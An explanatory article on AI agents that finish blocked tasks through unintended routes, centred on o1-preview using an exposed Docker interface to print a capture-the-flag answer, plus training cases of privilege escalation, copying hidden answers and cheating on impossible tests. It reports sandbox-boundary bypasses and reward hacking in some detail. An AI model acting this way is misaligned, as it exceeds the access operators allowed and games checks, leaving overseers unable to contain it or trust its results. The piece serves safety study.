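# AI agents that finish blocked tasks through misconfigured infrastructure

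## What a misconfigured environment is and how an agent meets one

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, in a loop, acting and seeing the result before it acts again. Companies use agents to write software and look after servers, and AI developers test new models on similar tasks. Sometimes an agent gets a *blocked task*, which nobody could complete in the intended way because a server is down, a file is missing, a permission is lacking, or no solution exists. The agent may stop and report the problem, or it may keep looking, find something its operators left open by mistake, and use that to finish the task.

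OpenAI (2024) described the first widely known case in September 2024, in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model's release). Its model o1-preview got the answer to a broken security exercise through an exposed interface of Docker, a program that runs software in isolated compartments. More cases followed in 2026, and in some, agents reached outside organisations' systems.

An agent's *environment* is everything it can reach while it works, including machines, files, services, the network and passwords. A *sandbox* is an environment that the operators set up to confine what the agent can reach or change. Problems start when the agent can reach or change more than the operators intended.

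### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the *harness*, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

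This loop treats an error message like any other output. The message goes into the prompt, and the model's next step depends on it. Developers design it this way because they want agents that recover from errors. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call it crucial that an agent get "ground truth" from its environment at every step. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls coding agents "brute force tools for finding solutions".

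Suppose an agent has to fetch a file from a server and the connection fails. The address may be wrong, the name lookup may be failing, the server may never have started, or a firewall may be blocking the connection. To find the cause, the agent runs more commands, much as a human engineer would, to check the configuration, try other addresses and see what else responds on the network. These commands also show the agent more of its environment, so diagnosing a fault and surveying the surroundings involve largely the same commands. An agent can therefore discover access it was not meant to have without looking for it.

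There is some evidence that broken tools do set off this kind of search. In its August 2026 technical report on a break-in by its own agents at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI found that the models involved had increasingly learned to probe their environment during training, and that they did so particularly when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working. This comes from the company's own review, after the fact, of models that had already caused an incident, so it says little about how common the habit is among agents in general. (Why training might strengthen it is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

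Anthropic's engineers point out that agents can also pause the loop for human feedback when they hit a blocker, and that developers commonly add stopping conditions such as a maximum number of rounds. In automated tests, though, often no human is available to give feedback.

### An agent, a target and a host

Picture one computer, the *host*, that runs two containers. A *container* is a compartment for programs. The programs inside share the core of the host's operating system, but, according to Docker's security documentation, they cannot see or affect programs in another container or on the host. The agent works in one container. The other holds its target, say a web server that somebody has made vulnerable on purpose. (A *virtual machine* is a heavier kind of compartment, an imitation of a whole computer with an operating system of its own. The host in this picture may well be one, running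 on a larger physical machine.)

Programs running in separate containers can still share a network. The agent needs some way to reach its target, and Docker compares the containers on one host to physical machines plugged into a common switch, which can exchange traffic unless someone restricts it.

The two containers are controlled through a *management interface*, a service for starting, stopping and changing other machines or containers. Docker provides this interface through a background program called the daemon, which normally runs with full administrative rights over the host. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users should control the daemon, and a separate Docker guide warns that opening the interface to the network without securing it can give outsiders the same rights. If the agent's container can reach the interface and no password or certificate is required, the separation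 between the two containers no longer provides much protection.

This is an easy mistake to make. Docker points out that a firewall may block every other machine from the interface and still leave it reachable from containers on the host itself. An operator who checks from outside will find the interface blocked, even though an agent in one of those containers can reach it. Docker has since ruled out the crudest version of the error by making the daemon fail at startup if someone exposes its interface over the network without encryption.

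A *credential* is a secret, such as a password or an access token, that gives its holder access to a service. *Egress* is network traffic from inside the environment to the outside. The strictest sandboxes allow no egress, but many allow a little because agents need to install software. Operators may route those requests through a *shared service*, a system that many separate runs use. In OpenAI's research environment, for example, containers fetched software packages from internal servers so that they would not have to contact public ones.

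The boundary can also differ from tool to tool. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies; tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. An agent may therefore be sandboxed when it uses some tools but not others.

### Misconfigurations, vulnerabilities and generous permissions

A contractor comes to an office building on a Saturday to repair a radiator. The office is locked and nobody answers the phone, but someone has left the master key in the door.

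A *misconfiguration* is a setting that gives more access than the operators intended, in a program that otherwise works as designed. It is like a working lock where someone made a mistake with the key. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in the program itself that permits what the design forbids, like a faulty lock that lets the door open at a hard push. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.

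Official usage is less consistent than this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* in its glossary of security terms. Some cover any weakness in a system or its procedures, and one covers only an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software". According to the glossary's *misconfiguration* entry, NIST generally counts configuration problems as vulnerabilities too, but one NIST programme that validates security products reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws, which is the more useful sense here.

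Distinguishing a misconfiguration from a software flaw is useful partly because the repair differs. An operator can correct a setting the same afternoon, while a flaw needs a patch from whoever makes the software. The agent also needs different abilities, since using a misconfiguration takes persistence and some knowledge of the system, while finding an unknown flaw takes real skill at breaking security. OpenAI (2026) made this distinction in a post on tests that outside partners had run on its models. In one test, a model reached the public internet from an environment that should have had no connection, and the company stressed that this had involved neither a sophisticated sandbox escape nor a zero-day. The same model then appears to have exploited a basic vulnerability in a real website, so the distinction applies to each step an agent takes and not always to a whole incident.

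Now suppose the building manager had deliberately given the contractor the master key, because cutting a key for a single room was a nuisance. The lock works and nobody has made a slip, but the contractor has more access than the job requires. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive access to tools among the causes of agent incidents, separately from tools with security flaws and tools that are unavailable when needed. The credentials for OpenAI's package server are an example of excessive access. The company deliberately gave them to its agents for installing software, and agents used them to leave messages for one another without exploiting any vulnerability.

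You can distinguish a misconfiguration from a generous permission by asking the operators whether they meant the resource to be reachable, but often there won't be a clear answer. A credential that allows writing when only reading is needed may reflect a decision, or a default that nobody looked at.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and missing safeguards

Many of the known cases come from security tests, and two features of those tests matter for reading them.

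The usual format is the *capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge*, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, from a vulnerable system. OpenAI tested its o1 models on more than a hundred of these, at levels from high school to professional, and allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. Scoring is easy because it only requires checking whether the agent has the flag, but that check doesn't show how the agent got it.

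That allows *reward hacking*, which means earning the score for a task without doing what the score was meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model is trained using a numerical reward for success, but people now use it for tests as well. In 2024, OpenAI used the term both for underspecified tasks where the model had found an easier way and for tasks that bugs should have made impossible.

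A solution can be unexpected without being a hack. According to OpenAI, most of the solutions that the o1 models found to the CTF challenges were shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but the model solved it with a simple one. Most people would call that a good solution, because the model still had to find a weakness in the system it was told to attack. If a model instead bypasses the challenge by using the infrastructure that runs it, the score no longer measures the skill the testers wanted to test.

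Developers also often run these tests without the safeguards of their released products. This is reasonable, because a tester who wants to know what a model could do in the wrong hands learns little from a refusal. The model may still have the skill, and a determined misuser may find a way past the refusal. So OpenAI tested "pre-mitigation" versions of its o1 models, which lacked the safety training added before launch. For the tests behind the 2026 incident, OpenAI switched off the classifiers, separate programs meant to stop high-risk cyber activity in its products. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works in a similar way. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

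This puts an agent with few restraints and instructions to attack something in an environment that has to contain it. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) distinguish *inner protections*, the constraints that training places on an agent's behaviour, from *outer protections*, the properties of its environment. They argue that current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. If that's right, a test that removes some of those protections depends on outer ones that few people have built carefully.

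Behaviour in such tests is therefore also a poor guide to behaviour in a product. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. The figure is OpenAI's own, and "can" suggests a favourable case, but even a much smaller drop would matter.

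### Three conditions

In the contractor's story three things came together, and the cases in the following sections can be checked against the same three.

1. The task is blocked.
2. An unintended route is open, meaning a way to the task's stated result that its designers neither planned nor approved.
3. The agent does not treat that route as forbidden.

If the office had been open, the contractor would not have needed the key. If there had been no key in the door, he would have gone home. If he had thought the key was off limits, he would have left it there, or at least tried the phone again.

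The first condition is the easiest to check afterwards, since engineers can usually find out whether the server was running. But during the task, the agent may be unable to tell an impossible problem from a very hard one for a long time. Agents can also take unintended routes when a task isn't blocked. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate their argument with BrokenBench, an invented benchmark in which an agent works in a container while the answers are stored on the host. The agent discovers that it can reach the host's management interface and uses it to read the answers. Every task in BrokenBench has a solution, but the agent takes this route because it is easier. A real case of this kind would meet only the second and third conditions, and repairing broken tasks would not prevent it.

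A misconfiguration can satisfy the second condition, but a vulnerability or a broad permission can too, so one has to ask exactly what was open in each case.

Most of the disagreement is about the third condition. An agent's *scope* is the set of systems and actions that it may use for a task, and operators rarely specify it in full. In an AISI test that OpenAI describes, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify what they were allowed to do with their open internet connection. AISI thinks that gap may have contributed to what followed. Scope is even less clear in CTF challenges, because the task is to break into a computer. An agent told to attack one machine on a small network has to infer that the machine next to it is out of scope.

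It is also hard to observe what an agent treats as forbidden. Investigators can look at what it did and at its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it was an open research question whether that text accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Still, an agent whose reasoning never mentions permission differs from one that notes a prohibition and goes ahead anyway. The second agent does not meet the third condition, and clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped it.

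## o1-preview and the exposed Docker interface, September 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI published a system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that work through a long chain of thought before answering. About a page of the card describes how o1-preview got the flag in a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge that should have been impossible. The press reports and blog posts discussed below draw on that page, and several got important details wrong.

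### What the model did

The model had to find a vulnerability in software running in another container, exploit it over the network and retrieve the flag. OpenAI explains that a bug in the evaluation infrastructure had stopped the target container from starting, but the model's only evidence of this was a failed connection.

o1-preview suspected a fault in DNS, the system that turns machine names into network addresses, and scanned the network for the target. This was sensible, since a machine may still be reachable at its numerical address when name lookup is broken. The target container wasn't running, so the scan could not find it. Instead, the scan found the management interface of the Docker daemon on the evaluation host, a virtual machine. A misconfiguration had left the interface open to the container network.

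Through the interface, the model listed the containers on the host and identified the broken one. It briefly tried to work out why the container would not start, and failed. It then had the daemon start a new copy of the challenge container from its stored files, with a startup command that printed the file containing the flag. Docker logs what a container prints, and the model read the flag from that log through the same interface.

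The vulnerable program presumably never ran in the new copy, and the model never attacked it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the copy started when the original had not. Perhaps the new command skipped the faulty part of the start-up.

The repair attempt and what followed deserve separate judgments. If the repair had worked, the model would still have had to break into the running target, so capturing the flag would have shown roughly what the testers wanted it to show, even though the model had used an interface that nobody intended it to have. By starting a copy that printed the flag, the model satisfied the scoring rule without doing the exercise. A system administrator might do both without concern, because reading a file off a machine that won't start is ordinary repair work, but printing the flag this way defeats the purpose of a test of hacking skill.

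The case clearly meets two of the three conditions in the previous section, since the task was blocked and a misconfiguration had opened an unintended route. It is harder to say whether the model treated the route as forbidden, because OpenAI published a summary and a diagram of the steps but not the model's instructions or any reasoning about whether it was allowed to use the interface.

### Why access to the daemon matters

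The Docker daemon has administrative rights over the host and uses them to carry out requests from any caller. Someone who requests a new container also chooses its settings, including which of the host's files it can share. According to Docker's security documentation, a container can share the host's entire file system and change it without restriction. A caller with no rights on the host can therefore use the daemon's. This does not require a flaw in Docker, because administrators need to be able to start containers with settings that give them broad access to the host.

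For this reason, engineers usually treat control of the daemon as control of the host. An operator can limit that control by running the daemon without administrative rights or by putting a filter in front of the interface to block dangerous requests. OpenAI mentions no such limits in its account.

The model used little of this power. According to the card, it listed containers, examined one, started another and read a log. The card does not report that the model read or changed the host's own files. The host was itself a virtual machine, so even full control of it would not have given the model control of the physical computer underneath.

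### The test and its scores

OpenAI took its set of more than a hundred challenges from hacking competitions. They covered websites, cryptography, analysis of compiled programs, attacks on running programs, and a miscellaneous category. An in-house expert checked that each challenge required at least two steps of exploitation and couldn't be solved by copying a textbook example. OpenAI waived this requirement for the high-school challenges, which it did not use to rate risk. It also required every task to have a working environment, but a task can evidently pass that check at selection and still break on a particular run.

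The model worked in a text-only version of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. It had 12 attempts at each challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Version tested | System card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
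| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview | December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, near-final | December 2024 | 46.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

The September results are for versions with safety training, which the model in the Docker episode lacked. But OpenAI says the final o1-preview roughly matched that model on these challenges, so its scores are the best guide to that model's skill. The final o1-preview solved none of the college-level challenges, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. Using the open interface evidently didn't require the kind of skill these challenges measure.

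It did require persistence, which the o1 models didn't always show. OpenAI observed that they sometimes failed to change strategy when their first one didn't work. In the Docker episode, the model moved from connecting to scanning, then to repairs, and then to making a copy. OpenAI called this a "noteworthy example", so it may well have been more resourceful than a typical attempt.

According to a footnote in the card, scores were positive for professional challenges but zero for college-level ones because the professional set was much larger and more varied. The footnote also contains the remark, mentioned in the previous section, that most of the models' solutions were unforeseen shortcuts. A model solved one challenge with a simple technique, but public solution guides show only an advanced one, so human solvers had apparently overlooked the shortcut too. If most of a model's successes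 are surprising, one caused by a fault in the test doesn't stand out, and somebody has to read the record of the run to identify it.

The 12-attempt rule makes this more important, because one flag obtained through the infrastructure is enough to count an otherwise unsolved challenge as solved. The Docker episode cannot have inflated any score in the table, because the table doesn't include the version involved. It could have added one challenge to that version's score, which appears only in a chart. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counted the flag.

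The December figures are not comparable with the September ones because OpenAI had updated its method. OpenAI described the resulting differences as slight, but o1-preview's score on the college-level challenges rose from 0% to 25%, which suggests that these scores depend a good deal on the testing method.

### Which model it was

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* and the popular science site ZME Science both attributed the episode to o1. The mistake is understandable because the September document is titled "OpenAI o1 System Card", but it covers o1-preview and o1-mini. The full o1 came out in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* correctly named o1-preview.

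The model in this episode was the unreleased "pre-mitigation" version of o1-preview, which lacked the safety training added to the public version. It is unknown whether that training would have changed what happened. The public version also attempted CTF challenges, so the training did not simply make it refuse this kind of work, but the system card doesn't report how it behaved when a target failed to start.

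OpenAI wrote in the December card that it had observed reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks with o1-preview but not with o1. This is good reason not to attribute the episode to o1, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI had fixed the behaviour.

If OpenAI had repaired the broken challenge or closed the interface by December, o1 could not have repeated the episode, whatever its tendencies. The December card doesn't record whether OpenAI had done either. The comparison between o1-preview and o1 also involves two changes at once, because "o1" in that card means the version with safety training.

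According to the web version of the December card, OpenAI ran these tests on a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the last improvements in the released version, which included better instruction-following. OpenAI judged that the results still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) disagreed and called the cybersecurity results "completely obsolete". He was complaining that capability scores looked too low, and it's not obvious what this implies for reward hacking. A model that follows instructions better might be more likely to respect the purpose of a test, or it might try harder to follow the literal instruction to get the flag.

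### Whether the model escaped

The word "escape" suggests that the model got out of the environment meant to contain it, and the OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer encouraged this reading. On the day of the release, he wrote in a post quoted by Tom's Guide that the model "broke out of its host VM" to restart the target and find the flag. He called it his favourite of o1's "best moments" in the card.

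According to the card, though, the daemon and the containers it managed ran on the host virtual machine. The model could do everything the card describes without leaving that machine. It also exploited no vulnerability in Docker, since the daemon did what it was designed to do for anyone who can reach it.

OpenAI also says that the security of its evaluation infrastructure did not depend on the separation between container and host or on the boundary of the virtual machine. By this account, the infrastructure remained secure throughout. Presumably another barrier limited what the virtual machine could reach, but OpenAI did not describe it, so outsiders cannot verify the claim.

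"Escape" therefore overstates the case, but the word has some basis, because a program in one container shouldn't be able to start others, and this one could. On a system whose operators did rely on containers to keep programs apart, the same access would have been a serious breach. If OpenAI is right, the episode was harmless because of a decision its engineers had already made about the infrastructure, and the model's behaviour had little to do with it.

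### Troubleshooting or power seeking

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects models to perform. In the same sentence, it said the behaviour also showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking".

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people want money for what it will buy. *Instrumental convergence*, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Having more resources helps with almost any project, and so does staying in operation. *Power seeking* means trying to gain resources, access or control beyond what one already has. These ideas matter to people who worry about advanced AI because they imply that a system with an innocent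 goal and no malice could still come into conflict with its operators.

OpenAI argues that the model pursued the goal it was given, found it impossible, gathered more resources (access to the Docker host), and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. The behaviour can still be called benign, since troubleshooting often involves gaining more access, as instrumental convergence would predict.

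Still, the qualifier "elements" matters, because instrumental convergence is a claim about many agents with many different goals, and this was one agent with one goal. The power seeking was also modest. The model came across the interface while looking for something else and, by OpenAI's account, used it only for the task. An agent that sought power in a more worrying sense would collect access it had no immediate use for, or keep access for later. The best counterargument is that the model took control of the infrastructure as soon as that became useful, without anyone suggesting it.

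Commentators were similarly divided. In his September 2024 post *GPT o1*, Mowshowitz listed instrumental convergence and "willingness to break out of a virtual machine" among the problems the new model had demonstrated. He argued that these are inevitable and arise by default, "the moment a model has something resembling a goal and ability to reason".

Most of the replies concerned other items on his list, which came from role-play tests by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, but two objections also apply here. One commenter pointed out that the model had sought power to achieve goals it had been told to pursue, which a simple instruction-following agent might also do. The same commenter asked how a single report could show that anything was inevitable, and suggested that this would take an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one factor at a time to find out which ones matter.

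Another commenter thought the two sides were partly answering different questions. Many technical researchers want to know whether a model would misbehave even if its developers had given it a good objective, while Mowshowitz wanted to know how likely misbehaviour was overall, including when the objective is bad. This explanation fits the Docker episode fairly well, because an instruction to get the flag, with no limits on how, would be a poor description of what the testers wanted. That makes the case weak evidence about models with well-specified goals, but it's still relevant to anyone who runs an agent, because operators often write incomplete instructions.

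In Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* ("Strawberry" was a nickname for o1), Scott Alexander argued that the model had not really gone rogue. In his view, OpenAI had told a hacking AI to hack, had forgotten to make an exception for the evaluators, and had configured its computer so badly that hacking it was easy. He got some technical details wrong. For example, he wrote that the model had edited how the sandboxes worked, when it had only started a container, but his main point doesn't depend on this.

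Alexander compared the episode with one involving the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana that was supposed to carry out computer science research on its own. The system had edited its own code to remove a time limit it had run into. He quoted Jimmy Koppel, who had examined the system and was unimpressed. Koppel said its coding component worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so when the error was that time had run out, the model removed the time limit. On this view, a loop that treats every obstacle as a bug is enough to explain what happened, without any desire for resources.

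The feedback loop explains the AI Scientist's behavior well. In the Docker episode, it explains why o1-preview kept going but not why it chose that particular route. Removing a limit that an error message names takes one step, whereas o1-preview had to find an interface that no error message had mentioned, work out what it could do with it, and try something else when its repair failed.

Alexander was only partly reassured. He wrote that people in about 2010 would have counted an AI hacking its way out of its testing environment as a clear sign of danger. Now that something similar had happened, it looked like the boring result of a bad set-up. He suspected that every such warning sign would look boring once a real system had produced it, which would make it hard to draw a red line anywhere.

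### One run among more than a thousand

OpenAI gave every version it tested in full 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges, for a total of over 1,200 attempts per version. The Docker episode was one of these attempts. OpenAI says that reasoning skills contributed to a higher occurrence of reward hacking, and it calls this case "one noteworthy example", so there were presumably others. It doesn't report how many there were, how many challenges failed to start, or how often the interface was reachable. Without these figures, nobody can calculate how often a model in this position would do the same.

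This was a single run, but it showed that a model with a low cybersecurity rating could find an exposed management interface, understand what it was for, and use it to get a flag from a broken exercise. The people who maintain test infrastructure have to close the interface however rarely agents would use it.

The run can't show why the model acted as it did. The cause could be its training, the instructions, the CTF setting (where the job is to scan networks and break into things), or chance. To separate these, a tester could break the same container on purpose, leave the interface open and run the agent several hundred times, changing one thing at a time. Some runs might include an instruction to leave the host alone, and others a simple way to report that the target is down. The tester could also compare versions of the model with and without safety training. OpenAI's account includes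 no such experiment and no second run of the broken challenge.

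## How training on broken tasks can reward the search for other routes

The Docker episode happened in a test, but developers also train agents on similar tasks, often with the same kind of scoring, and use the scores to update the model. If the broken exercise had been used in training, with a reward for producing the flag, o1-preview would have received the full reward for starting its own copy of the container, and training would have made it slightly more likely to do something similar next time.

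Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for finding another route through a broken task when the reward depends only on the outcome. A program checks the result of each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Judging the agent's method as well would require reading a record that may run to hundreds of commands.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives a model 64 attempts at one task and scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the average of the 64 scores from that attempt's score. It then makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Several published training methods work roughly like this, but the example is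 an illustration and not OpenAI's published method.

Suppose the task is broken and all 64 attempts fail. The average score is 0 and every attempt's score equals it, so the model learns nothing. The only harm is some wasted computing time.

Suppose instead that someone has also left a management interface open, and in one of the 64 attempts the agent uses it to produce the required result. The average reward is now 1/64. The successful attempt has an advantage of 63/64 and each of the others has −1/64, so training reinforces only the unintended route, on a task from which the model would otherwise have learned nothing.

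| Successes out of 64 | Average score | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none occurs | 0 |
| 1 | 1/64 | 63/64 | −1/64 |
| 32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | none occurs |

A lone success gets almost twice the advantage of a success on a task that half the attempts solve. Some methods also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which widens the gap to about 7.9 versus 1.

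The 63 failures may include attempts in which the agent correctly concluded that the task was impossible and said so. Those attempts get −1/64, the same as attempts that made no progress, so training very slightly discourages behaviour that the developer presumably wanted.

An agent can find even an obscure route during training. If it finds the route in 1% of attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. Developers run many attempts to give the model a fair chance at difficult problems, but this also makes it more likely to find the developers' mistakes.

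Training uses only the final score, so it reinforces everything the model did in a successful attempt, including the search that led to the misconfiguration. Misconfigurations differ between environments, so a memorised route would rarely work twice, and successful attempts on different broken tasks would mainly have the search in common. If anything carries over to new tasks, it is probably the habit of searching, although the arithmetic can't show that this habit does carry over.

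A flag is good evidence of hacking skill as long as breaking into the target is the only way to get it, so the reward in this example isn't obviously flawed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, where an agent can satisfy the scoring rule without serving its purpose, from insufficiently constrained environments, where the rule may be reasonable but a glitch or omission lets the agent bypass the challenge. Developers usually have to fix the first by changing what they reward and the second by changing the environment. But the two can be hard to separate, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

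### Two cases from OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes two training tasks in which agents earned a reward for using something they were not supposed to have.

In one case, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on a local machine, and the post's "updated" time had to show noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely and found that its browser was running with full administrative rights. It used the browser's access to give itself the same rights, then changed the post's time.

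This task was blocked, and the agent got around the block by using excess privileges that already existed. The instruction quoted by OpenAI specified what the time "must read" but set no limit on how to achieve that. An agent that took "must" seriously had a reason to keep going, and training then rewarded it for the result.

In the other case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw in this setup that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, and used it to copy the original into its submission.

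The library case fits the worked example less well. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the task was blocked, since the agent could have kept comparing outputs, and the agent exploited a vulnerability rather than a misconfiguration. The case shows that outcome rewards can reinforce an unintended route even when the task isn't broken. Unlike the timestamp case, it also includes a record of the agent considering whether it was allowed to do this. In an excerpt in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent's reasoning reads: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." Rewarding that attempt reinforced stealing the answer, and possibly also dismissing such doubts.

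Both cases are more elaborate than most. OpenAI says the vast majority of cheating in its training involves finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code. Other developers have seen the same kind of cheating. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents for a mixture of tasks, reports that models earned rewards by recovering a bug's official fix from a project's history, or by copying the function they were supposed to write from another copy of the code on the same machine. These agents didn't need to break anything, because the people who built the environments had left the answers where the agents could access them.

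### The rise in probing

After the break-in, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the records of past training runs for similar behaviour, reviewing the agents' chains of thought, actions and final outputs. It found that "out-of-bounds" probing of the environment had increased during a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in. This probing was mostly searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network and system settings, and trying to find the limits of the tools provided. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour, and that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

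That matches the worked example, but the evidence is thin. The chart covers "some part" of a single run, and the accompanying text gives no rates, so the probing could have become routine or only gone from very rare to slightly less rare.

OpenAI also used its own monitor, which it had tuned with hindsight to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The tuning probably raised the count throughout the run, so it wouldn't create an upward trend by itself. But a trend could appear if the model's written reasoning became longer or more explicit during training, because the monitor would have more to flag. Models also become more capable during training, and a more capable agent might probe more just because it knows more places to look.

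A developer could separate these explanations by training the same model twice, once with the broken and leaky tasks and once without them. OpenAI reports no such comparison, and nobody outside the company has checked the finding. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the July break-in at OpenAI's offices, but their scope did not include the earlier training incidents or confirming OpenAI's report. They found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat in July usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. This supports a link between blocked tasks and searching but does not show whether training created it.

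Two other papers bear on the role of reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, and finds substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero on identical tasks. This is close to the right comparison, but it involves only one pair of models, and the paper claims only an association. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in text versions of small grid worlds where the reward doesn't quite match what the designer wants. Reinforcement learning did not correct the agents' failures there, and it's hard to see how it could have, since the reward itself was wrong.

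### Why broken tasks stay in training

OpenAI says it tries to fix broken tasks but cannot easily guarantee that the intended solution works for every one, because infrastructure is unstable, misconfigurations are subtle and training runs are very large. In one example from its report, an agent without internet access was given a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The task and the network restriction were a problem only in combination.

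Unintended routes may also make broken tasks harder to notice. A developer who looks at success rates can pick out a task with 0 successes in 64 attempts and ask whether it works. But if the model succeeds once through an unintended route, the task looks like a very hard problem that the model is just beginning to solve, and developers generally want to keep such tasks. Somebody would have to read the successful attempt to discover that the task is broken.

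Even then, the reader has to decide whether the route was a bad one. OpenAI points out that people sometimes want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. Many of the o1 models' unforeseen shortcuts in hacking exercises were presumably good solutions. A developer who punished every unexpected method would train agents to be unimaginative.

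OpenAI plans to change what it rewards, and is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The worked example shows why the method must be graded too. Suppose 8 of the 64 agents report that the task is broken and each receive a reward of 1, while the agent that used the unintended route still receives 1. The average reward is 9/64, and the honest reports and the unintended route each have an advantage of 55/64, so training reinforces both. If the grader gives the unintended route 0, the honest reports each have an advantage of 7/8 and the route has an advantage of −1/8.

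To reward a correct report of a broken task, a grader must recognise that the task is broken. Developers can't reliably do this in advance, or they would have repaired the task. A grader has an easier job because it can check 64 attempts and their error messages first. But if it accepts such reports too easily, agents will learn to declare difficult tasks impossible.

### Experiments with impossible tasks

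Researchers can avoid having to recognise broken tasks by breaking them on purpose. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected answer, so that a test might require a function to return 5 where the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to prioritise the specification and not to modify the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by violating its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it did.

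OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems.

On the short LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting tasks when the instructions were loosely worded, but only 1% when they told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, similarly strict wording only lowered its rate from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues also let agents end these tasks by flagging them for a human, GPT-5's rate fell further, from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A large part of this behaviour, at least in the two OpenAI models, seems to depend on whether the agent has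 an acceptable way to stop.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, applied the same idea to newer models, using 20 small Python tasks that each had four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their combined 240 attempts. Sonnet's clean record evidently depended on the tasks, because Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found that it passed 39 of 180 impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 5 of 180 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 120 for Haiku 5.5.

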